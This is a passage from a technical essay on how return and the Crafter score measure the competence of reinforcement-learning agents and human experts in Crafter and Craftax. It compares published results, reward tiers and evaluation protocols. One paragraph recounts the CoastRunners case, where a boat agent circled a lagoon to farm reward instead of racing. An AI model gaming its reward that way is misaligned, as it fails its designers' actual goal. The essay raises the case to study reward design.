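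The experts were far from reliable at the hard parts of the game, so their record is a modest standard if competence means doing difficult things reliably. They made an iron pickaxe in 26 games and mined a diamond in 12, which leaves 14 games in which they had the right tool but never collected a diamond.

The experts unlocked all 22 achievements in a single episode in 5% of their games, a higher rate than that of the trained agents in Hafner's paper, none of which learned to mine iron. Burchi and Timofte say that their later agent unlocked every achievement at least once during evaluation, but it may have done so only across different episodes. Neither return nor score measures how often a player completes the whole list, since both combine success rates without recording which achievements occurred in the same episode.

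### If the experts had collected the easy rewards

Suppose the experts had unlocked each of the five easy achievements in 95% of games and otherwise played exactly as before. The last column shows the factor by which each change would multiply 1 + S, starting from the pooled score of 52.

| Achievement | Experts' rate | Rate in the example | Added to return | Factor for 1 + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
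| Collect a sapling | 67% | 95% | 0.28 | 1.016 |
| Place a plant | 24% | 95% | 0.71 | 1.063 |
| Make a wood sword | 45% | 95% | 0.50 | 1.034 |
| Place a furnace | 32% | 95% | 0.63 | 1.050 |
| Wake up | 73% | 95% | 0.22 | 1.012 |
| All five | | | 2.34 | 1.186 |

The experts would then average about 16.2 achievements per game instead of 13.9, and their pooled score would rise from about 52 to about 62, even though they would collect no more diamonds or iron. Their average would be higher than the 2025 agent's return of 14.8 and, by a small margin, the 2026 agent's 15.9. Their score would also be higher than the 58.1% of Burchi and Timofte's agent.

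The experts' lead over the 2026 agent is uncertain, because their 16.2 is a count of achievements, while the agent's 15.9 is a return, which also includes changes in health. If health changes lowered the experts' return by more than about 0.3 per game, it would still be below the agent's. In any game that ended in death, health changes would lower it by 0.9. However, adding the 2.3 extra rewards to the experts' published return of 14.3 gives 16.6, which is 0.7 above the agent's. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with the 2025 agent, because the experts' return would be 15.3 even after the full deduction of 0.9.

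A rate of 95% is realistic for most of the five. Rainbow, one of the weakest trained agents in Hafner's paper, collected a sapling in 97.4% of its episodes, placed a plant in 94.2% and woke up in 93.3%. The experts had a table in every game, so they would usually have needed only a little more wood to make a wood sword. The 95% rate is most doubtful for the furnace because it requires more stone, which players often needed for other things. Without that assumption, the experts would average 15.6 achievements per game and score about 59, which would still beat the 2025 agent but probably not the 2026 agent.

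The example also leaves out side effects. Extra errands take time and expose the player to monsters, which might lower other success rates. But more furnaces would probably have led to more iron tools, since the experts had iron but no furnace in at least 21 games.

This calculation uses only the figures in a table, and no one has tested whether people would play this way if asked. It does show that a change of priorities could produce a difference of one or two points in return. A player who stops to plant saplings gets a higher return than one who doesn't, without being any better at finding iron or surviving in a cave.

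Collecting the easy rewards would also raise the experts' score, so their score, like their return, understates what they could do. It would widen the experts' lead on score and reduce or reverse the agents' lead on return.

### Scores from all of training, returns from the end

The agents' returns come from the end of training, but their scores cover every training episode, including the early ones, when the agents acted almost at random. Those early failures lower the score but not the return, so the gap between the two looks larger than it is.

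Suppose an agent never places a furnace in the first half of its episodes and places one in 90% of the second half. Its final return includes 0.9 for furnaces, but its score uses a success rate of 45%. If the improvement instead comes halfway through its steps, and the agent dies quickly at first, more than half of its episodes will come before the improvement and the rate will be below 45%.

The experts' records include no such period because nobody counted their practice games. If the records also included 100 practice games in which the experts achieved nothing, every success rate would be halved. Their pooled score would fall from about 52 to about 26, slightly below the 2025 agent's 27.9, while their return over the final 100 games would not change. No real beginner is that bad, but the choice of games alone can produce a gap as large as the one Dedieu and colleagues reported.

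Kim and colleagues also published results at the halfway point, which make it possible to estimate how much this matters for their own agent. After 500,000 steps it had a return of 63.1% and a cumulative score of 20.1%. At the end of training the score was 35.6%. If both halves of training contained the same number of episodes, each final success rate is the average of the agent's rates in the two halves. The score is a concave function of these rates, so the final score must be at least the average of the scores for the two halves:

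35.6 ≥ (20.1 + S₂)/2

Here S₂ is the agent's score counting only the second half. It is at most about 51, almost the same as the experts' 50.5, and at least 35.6 if none of the agent's success rates fell between the two halves. The agent would reach the upper limit only if 1 plus the success rate had grown by the same factor for every achievement, which is unlikely because easy achievements usually level off first.

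Kim and colleagues' rerun of the 2025 agent with their own settings scored 13.1% at the halfway point and 27.2% at the end. The same calculation gives it an upper limit of about 41. If 60% of the episodes fell in the first half, the limits would rise to about 59 for the 2026 agent and 49 for the 2025 agent. The published figures therefore do not show whether the 2026 agent scored as well as the experts late in training. The 2025 agent is less likely to have done so, at least over the second half as a whole.

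Testing an agent on new episodes after training avoids the problem. Naderi and colleagues did this, and their agent's success rate for diamonds was 35%, compared with the experts' 12%, so agents can outdo people on hard tasks too. But this agent had played for ten billion steps, which would take a person about 63 years at five steps per second. It also received the contents of each cell as symbols, so it didn't have to learn to recognise objects in an image.

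### How much five players can establish

The ± figures for people and agents may measure different things. For the two agents, they are standard errors over ten training runs, which describe how precisely the researchers know the average. The ±10.5 for the experts is Hafner's ±2.3 converted to a percentage, and the paper doesn't say what that figure measures.

If ±2.3 is the spread between single games, and the games are independent, the standard error of the human average is 2.3/√100, or 0.23. The 2025 agent's lead of about 0.5 would then be slightly more than two standard errors. But the games come from only five people, and twenty games by one cautious player are weaker evidence about experts in general than one game each by twenty players. If ±2.3 is instead the spread between the five players' averages, the standard error is 2.3/√5, or about 1.0. The 2025 agent's lead would then be half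 a standard error, too little to support a claim that it plays better than experts generally. The 2026 agent's lead of 1.6 would be about one and a half standard errors.

The ±6.8 on the score doesn't show how much the players differ either. Hafner formed the groups of 20 at random, so each group probably mixes games by several people. If one player made most of the diamond runs and another mainly looked after crops, the published table wouldn't show it. The human score would then partly reflect variety between people, like the coin-tossing agent's score of 50.

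The human experts also played a slightly different game from the agents. They played Crafter, while both superhuman results come from Craftax-Classic. Matthews and colleagues kept the rules as close to the original as they could, but Craftax-Classic limits the number of creatures alive at once (three zombies, three cows and two skeletons) and generates its maps with a different kind of random noise. They describe the maps as qualitatively similar and say that Crafter rarely exceeds these creature limits.

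Dedieu and colleagues mark the human figures in their results as coming from Crafter, which may not match Craftax-Classic exactly. Their results also suggest how much a change of game and set-up can affect return. The agent DreamerV3 has a published return of 53.2% on Crafter, but it reached only 47.2% when they ran it on Craftax-Classic. They think the settings may be the cause. This six-point difference is more than twice the 2025 agent's lead over the experts.

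### People playing Craftax

Matthews and colleagues report that one of them needed roughly five hours of play in the full Craftax game to reach a first perfect run, in which the player completed every achievement. Five hours is about 90,000 steps at their usual playing speed, but the actual number may have been quite different because the player could think for as long as necessary before each move.

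Agents play Craftax far worse than expert humans. Kim and colleagues' agent reached 7.1% of the maximum return after one million steps, with a score of 2.4%. Matthews and colleagues trained another agent for ten billion steps, and it didn't get into the gnomish mines, the second floor below the surface. In a game this hard, ranking players by return gives the same result as common sense, which is that the person is better.

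The comparison is informal, however. The player had helped to make the game and knew its rules thoroughly, whereas the agents had to discover them. The player's first perfect run is also a personal best rather than an average, and the paper gives no success rates for the player's other attempts. The run shows that a knowledgeable person can complete Craftax after a few hours of play, but not how often that person or anyone else would do so.

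Later datasets of "expert" games may record trained agents instead of people. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of tools and data for Crafter research, includes 20,000 expert trajectories, all from two trained agents. One learned from the standard reward, and the other received an extra reward for collecting items. Comparing a new agent with these "experts" would measure it against other programs. For human performance, both Dedieu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues still used the 100 games from 2021.

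### What a fair comparison would need

A better study would have people and trained agents play the same version of the game on the same maps. The agents would stop learning before the test, and researchers would compute return and score from the same episodes. They could then also compare how many achievements each player unlocks in a single episode, and how often a player unlocks all of them.

The instructions matter as much as the maps. A study could give one group of people the list of rewards and ask them to collect as many as possible, and give another group only the rules. If the first group planted far more saplings without mining more diamonds, the difference would show how much of the human return depends on the goal people adopt. Everyone should also have the same limit on thinking time, since an agent that acts on a single image cannot pause to think.

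To compare learning as well as final ability, researchers would have to record people from their first game, so that practice counts towards their score as an agent's early episodes do. Counting steps would still not correct for the advantage of people who already know Minecraft, so results for newcomers should be reported separately.

Such a study would need more than five players to detect small differences. If players' averages really vary by about 2.3 achievements, around 75 players would be needed for a lead of half an achievement to equal two standard errors. For a lead of 1.6 achievements, about eight would be enough.

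Researchers can do some of this work without recruiting anyone, because Hafner published the recordings of the 100 games. They could recalculate the return, check how each game ended and count its achievements. This might explain why the published average return is 14.3 when the success rates add up to 13.9.

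## What published agent results show when both measures are reported

Return and the Crafter score rank twenty published agents from five papers in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But these agents range from one that acts at random to several that collect more reward than expert humans, and almost any sensible measure would separate such different agents. When two agents have similar returns, the one with the higher return has the lower score about a third of the time.

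### Twenty agents on both measures

Six of the agents come from Hafner's original paper. Seven come from *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023). These agents use PPO with an added step called achievement distillation, which trains the agent's network to predict the next achievement. The other seven come from three papers whose agents train partly inside a learned model of the game.

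The "return from" column in the table shows which episodes each return comes from. The scores cover all of training, except in Burchi and Timofte's results, which come from tests after training. The two MuZero rows, which Moon and colleagues copied from another paper, may also be exceptions. Returns are out of 22, converted from percentages where necessary.

| Agent | Results from | Game | Training steps | Return from | Return | Score (%) |
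|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMERALD | Burchi and Timofte | Crafter | 10 million | after training | 16.8 | 58.1 |
| Δ-IRIS | Burchi and Timofte | Crafter | 10 million | after training | 16.1 | 42.5 |
| ITC | Kim and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | last 50,000 steps | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| DreamerV3, large | Burchi and Timofte | Crafter | 10 million | after training | 15.4 | 39.6 |
| Best agent with a world model | Dedieu and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | end of training | 14.8 | 27.9 |
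| DreamerV3, medium | Burchi and Timofte | Crafter | 10 million | after training | 14.0 | 34.9 |
| MuZero + SPR, pre-trained | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million, after 150 million of exploration | not stated | 12.7 | 16.4 |
| Achievement distillation | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 12.6 | 21.8 |
| Best agent without a world model | Dedieu and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 1 million | end of training | 12.2 | 16.8 |
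| DreamerV3 | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 10.9 | 14.8 |
| PPO, improved | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 10.3 | 15.6 |
| LSTM-SPCNN | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| DreamerV2 | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| MuZero + SPR | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | not stated | 8.5 | 4.4 |
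| Rainbow | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| PPO | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Plan2Explore | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Random play | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| RND | Hafner | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| SEA | Moon and colleagues | Crafter | 1 million | last 100,000 steps | 0.6 | 1.2 |

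A rank correlation compares only the agents' positions in the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With a correlation of 0.98, either measure could be used to choose between two agents far apart in the table.

The twenty agents form 190 pairs. In eight of these, the two measures rank the agents in opposite orders, and one pair ties on return. Six of the eight reversals are among the 18 pairs whose returns differ by at most one achievement. Researchers usually compare new methods with slightly older ones, so these close pairs matter more to them than the overall correlation.

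The agreement also doesn't show that either measure is valid. Both rise when any of the 22 success rates rises, so an agent that improves at everything moves up both rankings no matter how difficult the achievements really are. Validating either measure would require evidence of competence from outside the table.

The full Craftax game provides a little evidence. Dedieu and colleagues' two agents and Kim and colleagues' ITC finish in the same order there as in Craftax-Classic, with returns of 4.6%, 5.4% and 7.1% of the maximum and scores of 1.2%, 1.5% and 2.4%. The order in the smaller game predicted the order in the larger one, at least for these three related agents. But return and score rank these agents in the same order, so the result can't favor one measure over the other. A test that could would take two agents that the measures rank in opposite orders and train both methods in a third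 environment.

### Reversals that come from the protocol

Five of the eight reversals probably say more about how researchers collected the figures than about the agents.

The largest is between MuZero + SPR, which plans by searching ahead in a learned model, and Hafner's PPO. MuZero + SPR has twice PPO's return, 8.5 against 4.2, but a slightly lower score, 4.4% against 4.6%. Some arithmetic shows that MuZero's two figures can't describe the same episodes. Changes in health can only lower the total for an episode, so a return of 8.5 requires an average of at least 8.5 achievements. For a given average, the score is lowest when the success rates are as uneven as possible, which here means eight achievements at 100%, one at 50% and the rest at zero. That gives

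101^(8/22) × 51^(1/22) − 1 ≈ 5.4

which is already above 4.4. The likely explanation is that the score includes early episodes, when the agent was worse, and the return doesn't. The pre-trained version of the same agent accounts for two more reversals, in which its lead on return is only 0.1 and 0.5.

Two other reversals compare agents trained for one million steps with agents trained for ten million. ITC has a higher return but a lower score than the large DreamerV3, and the same is true of Dedieu and colleagues' best agent compared with the medium DreamerV3. Unlike DreamerV3's score, ITC's includes its early failures.

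Burchi and Timofte's results are the cleanest in the table because their returns and scores seem to describe the same stage of learning. The success rates of their own agent, EMERALD, add up to 17.65 achievements. Subtracting 0.9 for an episode that ends in death gives 16.75, close to the reported return of 16.8, and the same calculation also works for Δ-IRIS. Including five variants of EMERALD and DreamerV3, they report results for nine agents under one protocol. No two of these agents rank in opposite orders on return and score, although three tie on return.

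### PPO against Rainbow, and RND against random play

In each of the remaining three reversals, the same researchers trained and measured both agents in the same way. Two of these reversals are in Hafner's paper. PPO has a higher score than Rainbow (4.6% vs. 4.3%) but a lower return (4.2 vs. 5.0). RND, which learns only to seek unfamiliar observations, has a higher score than random play (2.0% vs. 1.6%) but a lower return (0.7 vs. 2.1).

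Hafner's returns cover the last tenth of training and the scores cover all of it, but this difference did not cause either reversal. Adding up the success rates gives the average number of achievements over all of training, which ranks the agents in the same order as the published returns.

| Share of episodes with the achievement | PPO | Rainbow | RND | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 92.5% | 93.3% | 7.8% | 93.6% |
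| Collect a sapling | 66.7% | 97.4% | 34.1% | 50.2% |
| Place a plant | 65.0% | 94.2% | 21.4% | 44.6% |
| Defeat a zombie | 2.0% | 39.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Eat a cow | 12.0% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Collect a drink | 30.3% | 24.0% | 52.1% | 9.3% |
| Collect wood | 83.0% | 74.9% | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| Place a table | 66.1% | 52.3% | 16.7% | 4.4% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 21.1% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Make a wood sword | 20.1% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
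| Collect stone | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Average achievements, all 22 | 4.64 | 5.17 | 1.90 | 2.28 |

Rainbow's lead over PPO depends on the two sapling achievements. Without them, PPO would average 3.33 and Rainbow 3.26. Random play collects a sapling in half of its episodes, so Rainbow's near-perfect record with saplings shows that it reliably does something easy. PPO is better at almost everything that leads to tools, and makes a wood pickaxe more than four times as often.

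Whether score or return ranks this pair correctly depends on whether one values fighting or toolmaking, because the two weak agents have learned different things. Rainbow defeats a zombie in 39.6% of episodes, while random play almost never does, so Rainbow has learned to fight and PPO largely hasn't. PPO has made only slight progress along the tool chain. Hafner writes that PPO learned to make stone tools and furnaces, but its success rates are 0.1% for the furnace and 0.0%, after rounding, for both stone tools.

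Either lead could also disappear if the experiment were repeated. Hafner trained each agent ten times. If the ± figures in the paper are standard deviations over those runs, PPO's lead on score is about 2.6 standard errors and Rainbow's lead on return is about 1.4.

The case of RND is clearer. Random play has the higher return only because it nearly always earns the achievement for waking up and RND rarely does. A player can sleep whenever its energy is below the maximum, so an agent acting at random will soon sleep without having learned anything. If waking up earned no reward, RND would lead by 1.82 achievements to 1.34. It drinks more than five times as often as the random agent, gathers wood twice as often and places a table nearly four times as often. Return therefore ranks the two agents wrongly on any reasonable view of competence.

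RND also seems to have become slightly worse at collecting rewards. Its return of 0.7 at the end of training means at most 1.6 achievements per episode, compared with an average of 1.9 over all of training. That fits Hafner's expectation that agents without a reward may lose interest in a task once it is familiar.

### A reversal behind a published claim

The third reversal affects the main argument of Moon and colleagues' paper, that PPO with a larger network and two kinds of normalisation outperforms earlier, more elaborate methods on Crafter. Their evidence is that the improved PPO scored 15.6%, while DreamerV3, which has about fifty times as many parameters, scored 14.8%. But DreamerV3 had the higher return, at 10.9 compared with 10.3 for the improved PPO.

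PPO and DreamerV3 each had ten training runs, and Moon and colleagues report the standard deviations. PPO leads on score by about 1.2 standard errors, and DreamerV3 leads on return by about 2.5. DreamerV3's lead, which counts against the claim, is therefore the better supported of the two. It would still be fair to say that PPO does about as well as DreamerV3 with far fewer parameters. Achievement distillation clearly beats DreamerV3 on both measures.

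Dedieu and colleagues later ran the improved PPO with their own code on Craftax-Classic. Its return hardly changed, going from 46.9% to 47.4% of the maximum, but its score fell from 15.6% to 10.7%. If DreamerV3 kept its published score in that version of the game, PPO would now be behind it on both measures.

### How much a rerun can change

That rerun is one of several signs that scores vary more than the published margins of error suggest. Kim and colleagues' rerun of Dedieu and colleagues' best agent is another:

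| Version | Return (% of maximum) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 67.42 ± 0.55 | 27.91 ± 0.63 |
| Rerun in 2026 | 68.14 ± 0.42 | 24.89 ± 0.74 |
| Rerun with ITC's settings | 68.55 ± 0.72 | 27.24 ± 0.86 |

The first two rows are meant to be the same agent, though they would count as a reversal if they were different methods. The returns differ by about one standard error and the scores by about three, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the difference in scores. That difference may instead come from Kim and colleagues' choice of the faster variant or from their own code. A margin of error calculated from ten runs of one program doesn't cover such differences.

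The two reruns suggest another reason for the difference. They finished with nearly equal returns, but one learned faster, with a return of 54.3% halfway through training against 48.2% for the other. Because the score counts every training episode, the faster learner scored 2.4 points higher. A gap in score can therefore reflect how early an agent learned something, even when the agents end up equally able. Learning speed is useful for evaluating a learning method, but it doesn't measure how competent the finished agent is.

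Small changes to a single method can also produce reversals. Kim and colleagues tried five settings for two of ITC's parameters. Returns ranged from 71.1% to 72.5% and scores from 31.4% to 35.6%, and two of the ten pairs of settings are reversals. The scores varied by 4.2 points, which is more than the 2.4 points gained from the last of Dedieu and colleagues' published improvements.

Averaging over unequal runs has a similar effect. Dedieu and colleagues report both measures for 16 configurations of their agents on Craftax-Classic, each run ten times. The rank correlation between the measures is 0.95, and seven of the 120 pairs are reversals. All seven involve one of two configurations whose runs varied widely.

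In one of these, the agent began practising inside its model of the game from the start, before the model was accurate. The average return was 33.5 ± 10.1% and the average score 12.9 ± 4.1%. Five configurations with returns between 42% and 47% had lower scores. Dedieu and colleagues don't list the individual runs, but the averages look like a mixture of successes and failures. If five runs had matched the standard agent and five had achieved nothing, the averages would be 33.7% and 14.0%, with standard errors of about 11 and 5. The reversals would then arise because score rises faster than return as agents improve, so a few good runs raise the average score more, and they wouldn't show that any single agent had unusual depth.

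### When score moves and return barely does

Curious Replay is a version of DreamerV3 that prioritizes some stored experiences over others when learning. According to Dedieu and colleagues, it does better on only a few achievements, which improves the score but not the reward. They list a score of 19.4%, against 14.5% for DreamerV3, but give no reward figure to support the claim that the reward didn't improve.

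An agent's score can rise substantially with almost no change in its return. Suppose an agent with a score of 14.5% raises four achievements from 0% to 3.5% and changes nothing else. Its score becomes 19.4%, the same as Curious Replay's, but its return rises by only 0.14 achievements, or 0.6% of the maximum. An experiment with ten runs of DreamerV3 would not reliably detect such a small rise in return. It is debatable whether the agent has become much more competent, since it still fails at each of the four achievements in more than 96% of episodes.

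A comparison between Δ-IRIS and EMERALD makes a better case for score. EMERALD's return is higher by only 0.7, with a margin of ±0.6 on its own figure, but its score is higher by 15.6 points. Almost all of that gap comes from two achievements:

| | Δ-IRIS | EMERALD |
|---|---|---|
| Collect iron | 76.6% | 71.2% |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Make an iron sword | 1.6% | 41.6% |

Δ-IRIS finds iron slightly more often than EMERALD but almost never makes the two iron tools. Making them adds about 0.8 to the return and multiplies 1 + S by about 1.35, which would raise Δ-IRIS's score from 42.5% to nearly 58%. Two simplified versions of EMERALD have the same return as Δ-IRIS, 16.1, but scores of 51.6% and 53.8%. Hafner had already noticed in the first results that returns made the methods harder to tell apart.

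### Diamonds at 90% of the maximum return

Near the top of the scale, score becomes nearly as uninformative as return. Matthews and colleagues' PPO agent reached 90% of the maximum return after a billion steps, but that figure doesn't show its success rate for diamonds. Naderi and colleagues' agent trained ten times as long, by which point further training was bringing diminishing gains, and it still found a diamond in only 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes.

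If that agent learned to mine a diamond every time, its return would rise by 0.65, or 3% of the maximum. The score wouldn't reflect the change much better. Because the agent already mines diamonds fairly often, 1 + S would grow by only about 5%. The success rate for diamonds is needed to judge whether the agent can reliably finish the longest chain in the game.

Even that rate doesn't measure what happens afterwards. In Naderi and colleagues' test, 78.0% of the episodes with a diamond ended in lava, compared with 64.2% of the others. Walking into lava doesn't lower this agent's return, so an episode in which it mines a diamond and then walks into lava can have a higher return than one in which it survives without a diamond.

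### Planning with a language model

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mines diamonds far more often by using a language model for planning. The language model reads the game's manual and proposes skills, each with preconditions and effects. For example, making an iron pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, coal and iron. A planning program puts the skills in order, and PPO trains a separate policy to carry out each one.

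The language model's proposals can be wrong, for example about how much iron a recipe needs, so after the first successes at a skill, the model compares its description with what happened in the game and corrects the description. Training also gives earlier skills credit for later success. For example, a policy for collecting iron learns not to rush towards the ore if the player would get the iron but end up weak and next to a monster.

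This system collected a diamond in 88.2% of episodes on Craftax-Classic, 1.9 times the rate of the best method Zabounidis and colleagues compared it with. In the full Craftax game, it reached the gnomish mines in 9.1% of episodes, and the other methods never did.

The language model doesn't control individual movements. Zabounidis and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models crafted complex items more than half the time when they could write code for high-level commands. When the models had to control each movement, they succeeded only 70% of the time on basic items and never on complex ones. A language-model agent's results therefore depend heavily on which commands the model can use.

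The 88.2% isn't directly comparable with Naderi and colleagues' 35.0% either, because SCALAR started with a manual and a symbolic description of the game, while the PPO agent had to discover every rule through reward. SCALAR can also save the game at the point where a new skill begins and practise from there. The language model wrote the rewards for SCALAR's skills, including some for moving closer to a table, so the sum of those rewards is not a Crafter return.

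SCALAR's diamond rate doesn't determine its Crafter return either. Mining a diamond requires nine other achievements, so a rate of 88.2% means SCALAR averages at least 8.8 achievements per episode, but the average could be as high as 21.9. If SCALAR did little beyond what the diamond requires, it would rank below DreamerV2 on return, even though it mines diamonds more than twice as often as Naderi and colleagues' agent.

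## Experiments that change the reward

Published agents differ in how they learn, so comparing them can't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its reward. Experiments that keep the game the same and change only the reward schedule give better evidence. They also help to separate two reasons why an agent may play badly. The schedule may give more reward for the wrong behaviour, or it may reward the right behaviour but the agent never learns how to earn it.

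One way to check whether a reward schedule measures competence is to add up the reward that a competent player would collect. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. The reward schedule was wrong for training a boat to race, because people who raced properly earned less than the circling boat.

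The same check gives the opposite result in the full Craftax game. The maximum reward is 226, while the agent that Kim and colleagues trained earned about 16. The schedule would reward much better play, but the agent hasn't learned to play that well.

### Craftax's four tiers

In early experiments with Craftax, Matthews and colleagues gave every achievement a reward of 1, as in Crafter. They changed this schedule because agents that went down to the dungeon, the first floor below the surface, usually died soon afterwards and learned to stay away. They report this in a single sentence, without success rates or the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

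To encourage agents to attempt harder tasks, they sorted the achievements into four tiers with different rewards:

| Tier | Achievements | Reward for each | Share of the maximum | Share if each earned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 11% | 37% |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 24% | 27% |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 33% | 22% |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 32% | 13% |

(The text of the paper counts 65 achievements, but its list has 67, and the rewards of those 67 add up to 226.)

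A perfect player would act the same under both schedules, because completing every achievement earns the maximum either way. The tiers matter for an agent that is likely to die before finishing. Suppose an agent can still unlock two basic achievements on the surface but will die just after entering the dungeon. Entering now forgoes the 2 available on the surface, and earns 1 with flat rewards or 3 with tiers. The best plan under either schedule is to finish on the surface and then go down, but an agent has to discover that plan before it can prefer it. The flat schedule was therefore hard to learn from, though it did not favour the wrong behaviour in a perfect player.

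The tiers follow difficulty only roughly. The basic tier contains all 22 of Crafter's achievements, including mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant, which Matthews and colleagues call perhaps the hardest achievement in the original game. Entering the dungeon, which requires finding a ladder, gives three times the reward of either.

Matthews and colleagues then made reward the metric for comparing agents, so the weights they chose to draw agents underground also determine which agent ranks higher. An agent that completes all 25 basic achievements earns 25. An agent that completes 18 of them, enters the dungeon, opens a chest and defeats an orc soldier earns 27, because the last three achievements are worth 3 each. If every achievement were worth 1, the agents would earn 25 and 21, and the ranking would reverse. Somebody who cares about depth may well prefer the tiered ranking, but it still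 depends on the designers' choice of 3 rather than 1.

### A billion steps under the tiers

Matthews and colleagues trained five kinds of agent for a billion steps each, with ten runs of each kind. One used ordinary PPO and another used PPO with a memory of earlier observations. The other three added an intrinsic reward to PPO. RND and ICM reward an agent for reaching states that it predicts poorly, and E3B rewards it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the same episode.

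Memory helped with the intermediate achievements, but none of the five agents made progress in the two highest tiers, which account for 65% of the available reward. All of them entered the dungeon fairly often, the agent with memory most often, but almost none reached the gnomish mines on the floor below.

As training went on, agents got worse at some simple tasks. Their success rate for defeating a zombie fell, and it ended lowest for the agent with memory, which had the highest return. Zombies live only on the surface, and Matthews and colleagues explain the drop by saying that agents gave up smaller rewards there for larger ones underground. The agent with memory also ignored the ripe plant entirely. An agent that gives up both achievements loses 2 points, but it earns 6 by entering the dungeon and defeating one orc soldier. If every achievement had the same reward, the two pairs would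 be worth the same.

This explanation fits the schedule well, but the experiment doesn't prove it. An agent that spends more time underground would meet fewer zombies whatever its reason for going there, and the paper gives no success rates for agents trained with flat rewards on the same game. The nearest comparison is with Craftax-Classic, where every achievement earns a reward of 1. After a billion steps in that game, the agent with memory reliably completed every achievement except mining a diamond, which it did fairly often, and eating a plant, which it did very rarely. But Craftax-Classic has no dungeon, so the world was different as well as the reward.

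E3B had the lowest return of all the agents, clearly below that of plain PPO, but it completed one difficult achievement, eating a ripe plant, more often than any other agent. A plant ripens slowly and earns a single point, so an agent that maximises return gains little by waiting for it. An agent with an extra reward for unfamiliar states may come across a ripe plant anyway.

Training the agent with memory for ten times as long barely raised its return, but changing the maps had more effect. Matthews and colleagues also tested methods that select or edit the training maps without changing the reward. One agent, trained partly on maps with randomly swapped tiles, collected a diamond in more than 30% of episodes on those maps and in 7% on ordinary ones. Another reached the gnomish mines in 1% of episodes on its edited maps and almost never on ordinary ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest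 that the edited maps may be easier, for instance because resources lie closer to the starting point. If so, the agents could earn these rewards when what they needed was close enough, and the reward schedule was not what held them back on ordinary maps.

### Rewarding the target or the steps towards it

By 2026 a few agents, including Zabounidis and colleagues' planning system, had reached the gnomish mines or beyond. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) trained agents on skills that extend to the sewers, the third floor below the surface, but kept the player's health above a minimum so that episodes would not end early. Their result shows which skills an agent can learn when death is mostly prevented, and it can't be compared directly with the planning system's.

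The agent in *CODE-SHARP* never receives the game's reward. Instead, a language model reads the game's source code and writes short programs that each define a skill. Each program specifies when the skill counts as done and what the player needs first. The program for a stone pickaxe, for example, checks for wood, then for stone, then for a nearby table. If one is missing, the agent switches to the skill that supplies it. The agent earns a reward for every skill it completes on the way, so it only has to learn the last new step of each chain.

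These rewards also change during training. Each is roughly 1 divided by the agent's current success rate at the skill, up to a limit of 10. The reward is therefore about 2 for a skill the agent achieves half the time and about 10 for one it achieves a tenth of the time, a ratio of 5. If the rewards were set to raise the Crafter score, using the method that Zahavy and colleagues describe, the ratio between the same two success rates would be about 4.6. Bornemann and colleagues had a different purpose, to give an agent more feedback on skills it rarely manages, but their rewards emphasize rare successes to nearly the same degree.

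They then designed four tasks in the full game, each with up to 11 parts, and tested several agents on them. The score for a task is the geometric mean of the success rates on its parts. Every agent trained for two billion steps with the same protection against dying, and one trained for another 100 million steps.

| What the agent learned from | Crafting | Dungeon | Navigation | Mines | Average |
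|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards written by the language model | 66.5 | 87.4 | 12.7 | 35.6 | 50.5 |
| The game's rewards, then the task's | 58.1 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 39.2 | 47.9 |
| The task's rewards only | – | – | 0.5 | 4.7 | 12.2 |

The last two rows come closest here to a controlled experiment on the reward. Agents that trained only on the tasks' own rewards, which are what the test measures, did far worse than agents that first learned from Craftax's tiers. The extra 100 million steps are only 5% more training, which is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The tasks' rewards were correct in the sense that a perfect player would earn all of them, but agents rarely got far enough to collect those for navigation and the mines. Craftax's tiers gave agents rewards they could earn before reaching that point.

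The top row is harder to interpret because a language model also wrote a plan for each task from the learned skills and guided the agent through it. The agent's advantage in crafting and in the dungeon may come partly from that plan. Bornemann and colleagues think the game's rewards helped the other agent with navigation and the mines because the tiers give reward for going deeper.

*CODE-SHARP* also compares its method on Craftax-Classic with two earlier ones, ELLM and OMNI, in which a language model proposes the goals. Their success rates, averaged over the 22 achievements, were 39.8% and 39.2%. Return measures this average when every achievement earns 1, so it would hardly distinguish the two methods, even though OMNI's agent reliably made stone tools and ELLM's was mostly limited to tasks with few prerequisites. The *CODE-SHARP* agent averaged 67.2%, made both iron tools in over 94% of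 attempts and mined a diamond in 16%. These are success rates for an agent that has been told which skill to perform, so they don't add up to the return of an ordinary episode.

### A penalty for dying

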